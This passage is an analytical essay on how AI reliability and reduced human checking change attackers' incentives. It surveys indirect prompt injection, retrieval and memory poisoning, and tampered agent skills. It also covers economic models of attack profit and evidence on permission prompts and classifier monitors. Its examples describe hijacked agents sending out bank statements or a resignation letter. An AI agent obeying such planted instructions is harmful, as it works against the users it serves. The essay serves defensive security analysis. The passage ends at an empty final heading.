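# How reliability and user reliance change attackers' incentives against AI systems

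## What does it mean to attack an AI system that people trust?

An attack on an AI system is an attempt by an outsider to make the system serve the outsider's aim instead of its user's. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a person asks an AI assistant to look for an apartment that meets certain criteria. Whoever wrote one of the listings has hidden an instruction in it to choose that listing regardless of the user's preferences. The assistant reads the instruction with the rest of the page, obeys it, and recommends a worse apartment than it would otherwise have found. If the user signs the lease on this advice, they have no particular reason to suspect that anything went wrong, because the apartment exists and the answer reads like any other.

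An attack that succeeds in this way is a compromise of the assistant. Compromises plausibly become more tempting as AI improves, because systems that make fewer mistakes get less scrutiny and more responsibility, so an attacker who corrupts one may gain more. This argument has several steps, any of which could fail, and stating them properly takes a few definitions.

### Reliability and robustness

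Reliability, as used here, is how often a system gives correct results when nobody is trying to corrupt it. Robustness is how well it keeps giving correct results when someone is trying to. A user relies on a system when they act on its output, or let it act, without independently confirming that the output or action is right. The apartment hunter who signs without opening the other listings is relying on the assistant. The checking rate is the share of outputs or actions that a person or an automated check examines before they take effect.

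Relying on an AI system can be sensible. Checking takes time, and a user who has watched an assistant get hundreds of searches right has decent grounds for skipping the next check. But this track record is almost entirely evidence about the assistant's reliability, and little evidence about how well it resists attacks.

An invented example shows how much the two properties can differ. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 apartment searches in a month, and 20 of them bring up the doctored listing. On the other 9,980 it is right 99.9% of the time, so about ten users get a poor recommendation by accident. On the 20 it follows the planted passage every time, so the attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted, is 100%. Yet the assistant is still right in about 9,970 of the 10,000 searches, which gives it a monthly accuracy of about 99.7%.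 The accidental errors also benefit any one person much less than the planted ones, because they are spread across different apartments and landlords, while all 20 planted errors send users to the same listing.

Averages also mislead because the attacker chooses the inputs. The programmer Simon Willison argued in 2025 that a filter for malicious instructions that stops 99% of attacks is close to worthless as security, because an adversary will keep looking for the remaining 1% and needs to find it only once. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that outside researchers sent the company. It was written as a routine note about a restructuring, but it included a request that the reader's AI tool extract an employee's details and submit them elsewhere. When a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails, the attack worked in 50% of tests. A test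 using only ordinary emails would not have shown this weakness.

Engineers can also improve robustness without changing reliability. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, reports that training Google's Gemini model on synthetic attacks lowered the attack success rate without hurting its performance on routine tasks, though the post gives no figures. Still, the two properties are related. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that accidental and provoked failures share a cause. Developers train these systems instead of programming them rule by rule, so nobody can fully predict what they will do with a new input, and an attacker searches for the inputs that make them fail. Progress on this shared cause might well improve both properties, but how much it has done so needs to be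 measured.

### Routes of compromise

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) groups the ways to attack an agent by what its users take for granted. Users assume that the agent's information hasn't been tampered with, that its memory is accurate, and that its tools do what they should. Attackers have found ways to break each assumption.

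The attack in the apartment case is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in material that the system will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and the system follows them. This works because the user's request and the material to process reach the model as a single stream. Rescorla explains that markers separate the parts but are not enough to stop the model from mistaking one for the other. A reviewer who asks a model to rate a scientific paper may thus get a rating that the paper's author dictated. Rescorla cites 18 papers on a preprint site that were found in 2025 to contain hidden demands for a positive review, although it is unclear whether the demands had any effect. Gavish notes that in some products an injection may work without any input from the user.

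Poisoning means planting false or slanted material in what a system learns from, retrieves or remembers. The earliest opportunity is during training. Developers train large models on more text than they can vet, much of it from the open web, so an attacker who publishes the right material may get some of it into the next model. In one experiment that Rescorla cites, 250 planted examples were enough. Rescorla also describes Russia's "Pravda" network of websites as an attempt to influence models this way, by publishing disinformation in bulk. The approach is slow because the attacker has to wait for a developer to collect the material and train on it.

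Poisoning what a system retrieves is much quicker. Many assistants search the web before they answer, and a false page can affect their answers as soon as the search finds it. For the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), a journalist published a web page claiming to rank first among technology reporters at competitive hot-dog eating, citing a championship that does not exist. In less than 24 hours, ChatGPT and two of Google's AI products were repeating the claim. The journalist describes the page as just a set of lies. Poisoned retrieval is therefore hard to defend against, because a model that ignored every planted instruction could still repeat a planted falsehood. In practice, the two can have similar effects. In December 2024 tests reported in the Guardian's *ChatGPT search tool vulnerable to manipulation and deception, tests show*, hidden instructions on a fake product page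 made ChatGPT's assessment of a camera entirely positive despite bad reviews. Hidden text without instructions could also produce a positive assessment.

Memory makes poisoning last longer. Many assistants now store facts and preferences between conversations, and Microsoft (2026) describes how an outsider can add an entry to that store, for instance through a link that opens the assistant with a request already filled in. The assistant then treats the entry as if the user had asked for it. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a chief financial officer clicks such a link on a blog and weeks later asks the same assistant to compare cloud suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends the company named in the planted entry, and the officer's firm commits millions to it. Microsoft found real businesses using these links. In a later post, Microsoft (2026) adds that memory means the attacker doesn't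 have to succeed in a single exchange. The effect can also appear far from its cause, where defences are often weaker and the attack is harder to trace.

Attackers can reach an AI system by tampering with the add-ons and software packages it uses. Agents gain abilities by loading tools and "skills" (files that tell the agent how to do a particular job), which often come with documentation that the model reads and follows. Someone who controls an add-on can change its code or just its description. *A Finger on the Scale* (2026) describes a subtle version for shopping. It starts with a harmless skill that fetches candidate products, leaves that function and its output format intact, and adds selection rules and tie-breaking criteria that bias the later choice. A user who tested the skill would find that it worked. Software packages pose a more direct risk, because a programming agent that installs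 a malicious one may run its code with whatever access the agent has, which can include every file the user can open.

### Corrupted answers and hijacked agents

All these routes can lead to either a corrupted answer or a hijacked agent. A corrupted answer, like the slanted apartment recommendation in OpenAI's example, does harm only if a person acts on it, while a hijacked agent can do harm before anyone checks what it is doing. In another OpenAI example, a user tells an agent to deal with the night's emails, one of which comes from an attacker, and the agent finds the user's bank statements and sends them off. ContentGrip's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be solved* describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a user asked for an out-of-office message and the agent, following a planted email, sent a resignation letter instead.

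The two are technically similar. A model acts by producing specially formatted text, which the surrounding software carries out. In both cases the model has produced the wrong text, and the only difference is whether a person or a program receives it.

That difference changes what can stop the attack. According to OpenAI's 2026 guidance, an attacker needs both a way to influence the system and a capability that is dangerous when misused, so a designer can accept that some manipulation will succeed and restrict the capability. ChatGPT's agent, for example, asks for confirmation before completing a purchase. Rescorla recommends assuming the worst of the model and using the agent's permissions to limit the damage, but points out that this doesn't help in the case of the paper with the dictated review. A model needs no dangerous permissions to give a slanted opinion, so once it has failed, the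 remaining defence is a reader who doubts it.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Among those who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% picked one, barely above chance, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to push sponsored titles. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, as an attacker would presumably want, 40.7% picked a sponsored title, and only 14.6% of those users reported any bias. The experimenters instructed the model themselves, so the study measures the effect of a slant once it is in place, not how easily an outsider could introduce one. The choice was also low-stakes, and people may be more careful with a decision like signing a lease.

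People can lose money by following bad advice from an AI system. In June 2026, Android Authority reported findings from the scam-detection service Ask Silver that ChatGPT had shown shoppers cloned versions of well-known stores. Shoppers who ordered from these sites lost their money and exposed their payment details. The article gives no evidence of hidden instructions to ChatGPT, and the fraudsters may just have built convincing sites.

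People do little better at spotting a compromised agent in the middle of a task. Li and colleagues gave 303 participants realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate from a pile of résumés, with the help of an agent that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the attack. Some of the tasks show how closely a corrupted answer is linked to a hijacked decision. A hidden note in a résumé corrupts the agent's ranking, but the harm occurs only when a manager hires the wrong person. If the company lets the agent send the offer itself, the same note hijacks the decision. Relying on a system to act removes the period in which a corrupted answer is still harmless.

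### The attacker's side of the ledger

In April 2026, security researchers at Google wrote in *AI threats in the wild* that attackers generally weigh cost against benefit. Indirect prompt injection used to seem exotic and difficult, and a compromised system often could not carry out malicious actions reliably. Both cost and benefit are now changing, because more capable systems are more valuable targets and attackers have begun to automate their work with AI agents, which makes attacking cheaper. The researchers expected attempts to grow in both scale and sophistication.

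An agent that fails at a third of its user's tasks will fail at an attacker's tasks too, so a more capable agent is more useful to whoever controls it. Google's statement about malicious actions relies on this point and does not mention how closely users check the agent's work. If users also check less, attackers would have more to gain, but that claim needs its own evidence.

The whole argument holds only if people check less as systems get better, and they may not. Users could keep examining the few outputs that matter most, and companies can keep the checking rate from falling by building in confirmation steps or automated monitors.

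Less checking then has to increase what an attacker gains. That gain depends on how often attacks get past the user and how much each success is worth, so an unchecked assistant that only suggests recipes is a poor target. An agent with access to a bank account may be a good one even if its owner is fairly careful.

Attackers also have to notice the opportunity and prefer attacking the AI system to defrauding people directly, which they already know how to do. In November 2025, OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection to a significant degree, and Google's scan of public web pages found mainly pranks, experiments and other unsophisticated attempts. Some attempts are more purposeful. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

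Finally, defences have to fall behind, and this is perhaps the hardest step to judge. Willison (2026), long a sceptic, reports that recent models have become much harder to attack with prompt injection. He cites an email assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 that did not reveal its secret in 6,000 attempts, but still advises against any deployment where one successful attack would do irreversible damage. A month later, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. OpenAI compares the problem to online scams against people, which defenders keep fighting without expecting to eliminate. Attacks can also stay just as worthwhile even as defences improve, because if the value of a successful attack doubles, halving the success rate leaves the expected gain unchanged.

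## How does less checking change what an attack is worth?

Economists have treated crime as a weighing of gains against costs since 1968, when the American economist Gary Becker published the essay that set out the approach. Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted in 1974), assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this account offenders have the same basic motives as other people and differ in their costs and benefits. Becker writes the expected value of an offence as

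p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

Here Y is the gain from the offence, including any satisfaction beyond money, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment in money terms, and U measures how much the offender values a given income. For someone indifferent to risk, the expression reduces to Y − pf, the gain minus the expected punishment. Offending also becomes less attractive when honest work pays better.

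Becker was mainly interested in the probability of conviction (p) and the punishment (f), because governments choose how much to spend on police and how severely to punish. Users of AI systems have little influence over either, but their checking affects the attacker's gain (Y), since an attacker usually collects nothing from a compromise that someone catches in time. The size of this effect depends on the other steps between planting an attack and getting paid.

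### The attacker's profit

Take an attacker who plants an instruction on web pages for AI agents to find. A simple model of the expected profit is

profit = N · s · x · (1 − v) · G − K

- N is the number of exposures, meaning occasions on which an AI system reads the planted material.
- s is the attack success rate, counted here at the point where the system starts to follow the attacker. A test that scores only finished attacks measures s and x together.
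- x is the chance that the hijacked system then completes the attacker's task.
- v is the chance that a check stops the result before it takes effect.
- G is the average gain from each completed task that gets past the checks, after the cost of turning it into money.
- K is the total cost of the attack. It includes Becker's expected punishment and the value of the attacker's time in its next best use, which might be an older kind of fraud.

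The formula closely resembles one that Florêncio and Herley (2011) used in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* for attacks on ordinary internet users. They multiplied each user's chance of succumbing by the gain from that user and added up the results. They then multiplied the total by the chance that the service provider, such as a bank, fails to stop the fraud, and subtracted the cost. The version here uses averages instead of a sum. It also includes x because a hijacked agent has to be competent enough to do the job.

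An example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. Suppose the planted pages reach 10,000 agents, 1% of them follow the instruction, each completed theft is worth $200, and the operation costs $5,000. The table varies only the agents' competence and the amount of checking.

| Invented case | x | v | Thefts that succeed | Takings | Profit | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
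| Weak agents, close checking | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5 | $1,000 | −$4,000 | 5% |
| Better agents, close checking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | $1,800 | −$3,200 | 2.8% |
| Weak agents, light checking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | $5,000 | $0 | 1% |
| Better agents, light checking | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 | $9,000 | $4,000 | 0.56% |

With weak agents and close checking, the attacker loses $4,000. Better agents alone still leave the attacker with a loss, while lighter checking alone lets the attacker break even. With both changes, the same attack makes $4,000, even though the systems are exactly as easy to hijack as before.

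The last column holds the break-even success rate, which is the value of s at which the takings just cover the cost:

s* = K / (N · x · (1 − v) · G)

The success rate an attacker needs to break even falls from 5% to about 0.56%, a factor of nine. Lighter checking contributes a factor of five and better agents a factor of 1.8. For a developer, this break-even rate is probably the most useful way to read the formula. If 2% of attempts on a system succeeded, the attacker would lose money in the first case and earn $13,000 in the last.

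### Why the first lapses in checking matter most

The attacker's takings are proportional to 1 − v, the share of results that escape a check. If checks never miss an attack, v is the checking rate. Lowering that rate from 99% to 90% raises the unchecked share from 1% to 10% and multiplies the takings by ten, while lowering it from 50% to 40% raises the unchecked share from 50% to 60% and multiplies them by only 1.2. A firm that starts out checking nearly everything can therefore lose most of its protection while its staff still feel that they check nearly everything.

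Real checks miss things, which weakens this effect considerably. If a check catches only 80% of the compromised results it examines, then v is 0.8 times the checking rate. The fall from 99% to 90% then raises the share that gets through from about 21% to 28%, an increase of about a third. When checks are very poor, their number hardly matters. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, only 8.6% of participants noticed that their agent had been working against them. If noticing is a fair stand-in for v, an attacker would gain only about 9% more from users who never looked at all. So the argument that falling checking rates attract attackers applies mainly where the checks work, for instance where a second person confirms bank details by telephone or where software compares a payment with an approved list.

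People also check large transfers more carefully than small ones, so v tends to be high where G is high, and multiplying the average G by one minus the average v overstates what the attacker earns. Suppose half of the hijacked tasks are worth $20 each and nobody checks them, while the other half are worth $380 each and users stop 90% of them. The average gain is $200 and the average v is 0.45, so the averages give $110 per completed task, but the attacker actually earns $29. Users who keep checking the few things that matter can leave most of the rest unchecked without losing much, provided they know which things matter. They may not know, since the apartment listing in OpenAI's example looked like any other.

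Checking may also change abruptly. *Position: Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) models a person who works through a series of tasks with an AI system. The person's reliance score rises after the system performs well and falls after it performs badly. In the simplest version of the model, the person adopts the system's prediction, even a manipulated one, if the score is at or above a fixed threshold. Below the threshold, the person uses their own judgement, and the manipulation has no effect on the decision. The paper therefore describes an attack that fools the AI system as "only halfway successful", because the person must also adopt the manipulated prediction.

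For a single user, this means v drops from 1 to 0 when trust crosses the threshold. Thresholds presumably differ between people, so across a population 1 − v would be the share of users whose trust is above their own threshold. That share could rise quickly after a run of good performance if many thresholds are close together. An error that the user notices lowers the score, so the attacker may also lose the chance to exploit the following tasks. In the fuller version of the model, riskier tasks lower the score too, which fits the point about large transfers.

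But the threshold is an assumption, and Fan and colleagues explored it only in simulations without human participants. They also assumed that an attack never distorts the person's judgement, which seems optimistic given the 8.6% figure. Whether real users check less as systems improve is a separate empirical question.

### How reliability raises the other terms

A more reliable system probably increases N, because more people use it and they use it for more things. This increase takes almost no extra money or effort from the attacker. Someone who has already planted a page doesn't have to spend or do anything more for 20,000 agents to read it instead of 10,000.

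The effect on x depends on what the attacker wants done. An agent that could already forward a file reliably is no more useful to a thief after an upgrade. Upgrades matter more for longer jobs, because errors compound. Suppose diverting a supplier's payment takes ten steps, and the agent has to get all of them right. An agent that gets each step right 93% of the time finishes about 48% of such jobs, while one with a 99% success rate per step finishes about 90%. A modest improvement in per-step reliability is therefore enough to produce the change in x in the worked example.

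The attacker's gain, G, rises if people hand agents more valuable work. A company that has watched an agent prepare invoices correctly for a year may let it pay them too. An attacker who compromises the agent can then trigger a payment instead of just a wrong draft. G probably grows more slowly than the sums the agent handles, since banks can reverse some payments and large ones draw attention.

These changes multiply. If N, x, 1 − v and G each increase by half, the takings grow about fivefold, and s would have to fall by 80% to cancel the increase. Developers do reduce s, and harder targets may also raise K because attackers need longer to find something that works. Attack success has to be measured to tell whether these defenses are keeping up with the growth in the other factors.

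Not every improvement helps attackers. In the invented example, attacking agents with x = 0.9 and v = 0.9 still lost the attacker money, and a firm could increase that loss by using some of the time its better agents saved to improve its checks.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

Many attacks that work in a demonstration would lose money in practice. Florêncio and Herley observed that most internet users ignore most security advice, yet estimates put the share who have an account hijacked in a given year below 5%. If criminals exploited every weakness, the harm would be far greater. Their explanation is that an attacker who targets a large population earns the average return, which is often terrible even when some victims would be very profitable.

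Florêncio and Herley's best-known example concerns people who use their dog's name as a bank password. They suppose that 1% of customers do this, that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of them, and that it can find the bank username for 1% of those. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people attacked. If the method is that simple, perhaps 100 attackers try it and all break into the same accounts, so each can expect only one account's worth of money for every 100 million people attacked.

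Attacks on AI agents also need several conditions to hold at once. The agent must read the planted page, follow its instructions, have access to something valuable, finish the task and escape a check. Attackers can get in each other's way too, since an agent choosing an apartment can obey only one of the landlords who have planted instructions for it. Growing reliance could relax several of these conditions together, whereas in the dog's name example, nothing comparable was making pets' names easier to look up.

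When an attack is unprofitable, even people who do nothing to protect themselves are safe from it. In the worked example, a user who never checks anything is safe as long as most others check closely, because nobody runs a campaign that loses $4,000. Once average checking falls far enough, the campaign starts and reaches careful and careless users alike. Careful users can still stop most of what reaches them, but they now face attacks that nobody would have sent before. Florêncio and Herley add that careless users are safer when they are careless in different ways, because no single attack then works on enough of them. This is less reassuring for AI systems, because many people use the same few assistants and one planted instruction may work on all of them.

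#### Mass and targeted attacks

Whether an attack is profitable also depends on how its cost grows with the number of people attacked. In his 2010 paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley separates mass attacks, which cost about the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take some effort for every victim. The rewards of a mass attack grow in proportion to the number of people it reaches, so, as Herley put it in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, "you attack everyone as often as possible". Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need victims of well above average value. This rules out nearly everyone when value is concentrated in a few people, as with wealth, where fewer than 2% of Americans are above average.

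A hidden instruction on a public web page is a mass attack, and an email written to fool one company's agent is a targeted one. If Herley's argument holds, ordinary users should worry mostly about mass attacks. But Herley made that argument before language models could write thousands of tailored messages. If they reduce the effort per victim enough, some targeted attacks will start to work like mass attacks.

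Targeted attackers also have to work out whom to attack. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that they lose money on every attacked target that yields nothing, and that the share of good targets they can profitably pursue drops sharply as good targets become rarer. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, which Microsoft posted in 2016, gives an example. If one person in 10,000 is a viable victim and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among viable victims as among everyone else, and few such signs exist.

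The same calculation shows that when unchecked agents become common enough, attackers succeed more often and no longer have to select their targets. If 1% of firms let an agent pay invoices without review, an attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts to break even has to find a sign roughly five times as common among those firms as among the rest. If 10% do, the attacker can pick firms at random and still come out ahead, assuming the attack works on every unchecked agent.

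#### From access to money

An attacker also has to turn a compromise into cash. Herley reports that many stolen assets were worth little. Criminals around 2010 paid $100 to $180 for access to a thousand hijacked computers in rich countries, and the network behind a third of the world's spam earned its owners about $2.7 million. Stolen bank passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the account balances, because banks can reverse transfers. Thieves needed "money mules" to accept the reversible payments and send the money on in an irreversible form, and mules were scarce.

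For this reason, it makes sense to keep x and G separate from s. Getting an agent to obey gives an attacker only access. An agent that can send cryptocurrency is a more worrying target than one that can read a bank statement, because the payment is hard to reverse and the attacker doesn't need a money mule. Mascellino described websites containing hidden requests for agents to send cryptocurrency, which is consistent with this.

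#### Evidence from software flaws

Software security offers rough support for the claim that attackers leave most opportunities alone. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. The total for all of 2025 was about 48,000, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Even so, Cornelißen reports that the share of flaws attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%.

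Estimates of the share of published flaws that are exploited depend on who is counting. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published flaws rose by 105% but additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by only 37%. If the share had stayed at 1.4%, exploited flaws would also have doubled. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports that Google, which uses a narrower definition, counted 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited from January to August 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such counts, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because more organisations can now register a flaw, which inflates the published total.

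All of these counts miss exploitation that nobody has noticed. A low share could also have causes other than poor profits, such as quick repairs or flaws that are hard to use. It is also a poor guide to total harm, because attackers can use one good flaw against thousands of machines. Similarly, nearly all known prompt injections could go unused while a handful do most of the damage.

### Which terms can anyone measure?

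The company that runs an AI system can estimate N for a known malicious page by checking its logs for how often the system opened the page, but outsiders mostly can't. Researchers routinely measure s, but on attacks they chose themselves, and a real attacker may have better or worse ones. Tests of how well agents complete ordinary tasks are a reasonable proxy for x, though an attacker's task, such as stealing a file, may be harder or easier than an ordinary one, such as booking a flight.

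The evidence for v is thinner. A firm can measure the checking rate by recording how often its staff open, edit or reject an agent's work. The chance that they would catch a deliberate manipulation is harder to measure, because someone has to attack them to find out, as Li and colleagues did. Fan and colleagues reviewed 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks from 2021 to 2025 and judged that only nine engaged meaningfully with the people who use the systems.

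G and K are largely guesses. Criminal markets reveal some prices, but Herley notes that widely quoted estimates of cybercrime losses have been wrong by orders of magnitude. The formula also fits poorly when the attacker wants something other than money. If a government wants a rival's documents, G has no market price, and the government may accept costs that a thief could not afford.

The takings are a product of five factors, so errors in the factors multiply too. If each factor could be as low as half or as high as double its estimate, the takings could be anywhere from 1/32 of the estimate to 32 times it, which makes a predicted profit in dollars unreliable. Comparisons are more reliable. If a company knows that the share of its agent's payments escaping an effective check has risen from 2% to 10%, it can conclude that the takings from attacking those payments have risen about fivefold,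 other things equal, without knowing the original amount.

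## Do people check AI less as it becomes more reliable?

Coding agents provide some of the best evidence on how people check AI systems, because the software can record what users approve. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default for permission before each action, such as running a command. Refusing a harmful command stops it before it takes effect, so the share of harmful commands that users refuse is a fairly direct measure of v, the chance that a check stops a compromised result.

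### The permission-prompt experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people use permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester decided.

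Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, and the remaining 110 got past both. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

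Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline would increase an attacker's takings by only about 14%, because about 83% of the commands were already getting through early on, and that share rose to about 95%. Replacing the testers with the classifier makes a much bigger difference, cutting the share that gets through from 86% to 11%.

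The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own code, and people might read prompts more carefully when their own files are at risk. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful, and the command was an obvious one. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. A filter that blocked every command would have scored 100% in this comparison, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked.

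More importantly, the experiment did not vary the agent's reliability. Testers may have refused less often over time because they had come to trust the agent, but tiredness or a habit of clicking "approve" could have caused the same decline.

### How programmers check agents in their own work

Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. This is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems, because most commands are harmless and even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier approval rate of 93%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, so they are weak evidence that the rate has risen.

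Better evidence comes from users who turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allow practically any command.

Users also remove checks as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

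Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to users moving from approving each step to supervising. Users who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, but those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. If this explanation is right, part of the apparent fall in checking is a change in how people check.

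Supervision is probably a weaker defence against attacks than against misunderstandings. People most often interrupted an agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Such interruptions help the agent do its job, but they may come too late to stop an attack, because a command that sends a private file to a stranger can finish before a supervisor has read it.

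Users do push back when they have something substantial to judge. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, rather than because they spotted a mistake. Still, programmers seem to be paying attention, though much more to the direction of the work than to its individual steps. An attacker could benefit from this, because an agent often reads a web page containing a planted instruction only after the user has approved the plan.

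None of these figures isolates the effect of reliability. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product and may have been more trusting from the start. Some of the change may also reflect users adjusting a strict default setting to suit their preferences, according to the text of the February study reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The Decoder also reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady across model releases. If users were responding only to the model's abilities, one would expect a jump when a new model came out. Users seem to extend trust gradually, so changes in how much they check may lag behind changes in reliability by months.

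The same study gives some reason to doubt that people reserve their checks for the hardest work. Among customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models, 87% of actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% in complex tasks. But complex tasks are not always high-stakes, and a person editing one line of code is often already at the keyboard.

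### What people outside programming say they do

Most other users leave no comparable record, so researchers have to ask them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check AI results at least sometimes, including 13% who said "always", and 24% said they check rarely or never.

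People may well overstate how much they check, and a single survey can't show a trend. Respondents' reasons for not checking are more informative. Some had checked at first and stopped after a long run of satisfactory answers, as the argument predicts. Others said that their uses were unimportant, or that checking defeated the purpose of a time-saving tool. But respondents who were very familiar with generative AI had 2.6 times the odds of saying that it often makes mistakes, compared with those who were not familiar with it, so familiarity did not simply lead to trust.

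People's beliefs about a system's reliability do seem to affect whether they check it. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University experiment. Researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students who received the warning about summaries verified them significantly more often. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and verification of mathematics remained low. Some participants said they already trusted ChatGPT's mathematics, while others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate a real deadline.

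The same article cites a database of more than 1,400 cases over three years in which courts dealt with AI errors, many of which were invented citations in lawyers' filings. Some lawyers failed to check their citations even though they knew a judge might sanction them, so high stakes do not guarantee checking. But the database contains only the errors that somebody caught, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without incident. The number of new decisions had levelled off at about 350 to 400 a quarter, which could mean that lawyers were checking more or that the tools were producing fewer false citations.

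### Older research on watching machines

Psychologists studied this problem in aviation and other fields long before chatbots. Automation complacency is their term for people's tendency to monitor an automated system less closely when it seems to be working well. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises this literature as showing that operators of highly reliable systems verify less as the failure rate drops.

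Parasuraman and Manzey explained complacency by where people direct their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that they found people especially likely to skip independent verification under a heavy mental load. If attention is scarce, an operator with three things to watch will neglect the one that hardly ever fails, and a busier operator will neglect it sooner. Reliability and workload therefore reinforce each other, which makes their effects hard to separate outside a laboratory.

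Complacency mainly makes people look less often. Even when they do look, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated it in visual search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when they reduced the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30% of targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, and that the effect has been difficult to reduce.

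*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say that none was present, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. They wanted stronger evidence before reporting a target. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands might likewise notice something odd and still approve the command.

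Both effects lower v. Suppose a reviewer first examines 90% of an agent's actions and catches 93% of the bad ones among them, so 16% of bad actions get through. As the agent improves, the reviewer examines only 50% of its actions and catches 70% of the bad ones among those. Now 65% of bad actions get through, about four times the earlier share. The checking rates are invented, but the detection rates come from Wolfe's experiment.

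The laboratory figures may be too pessimistic for AI users. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was stronger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, which real reviewers seldom do. They also found signs that small studies were more likely to be published if they reported large effects. Rarity alone can hardly explain Anthropic's results, where testers late in a session missed about 95% of the dangerous commands. Unlike Wolfe's participants, who knew they were searching for something, many of Anthropic's testers probably weren't searching at all.

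People may not start checking an AI system less until some time after it becomes more reliable. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect system is, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless and give each visible error too much weight. If so, attackers would do best against systems that had recently stopped making visible mistakes, whatever their overall accuracy.

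### Does reliability itself reduce checking?

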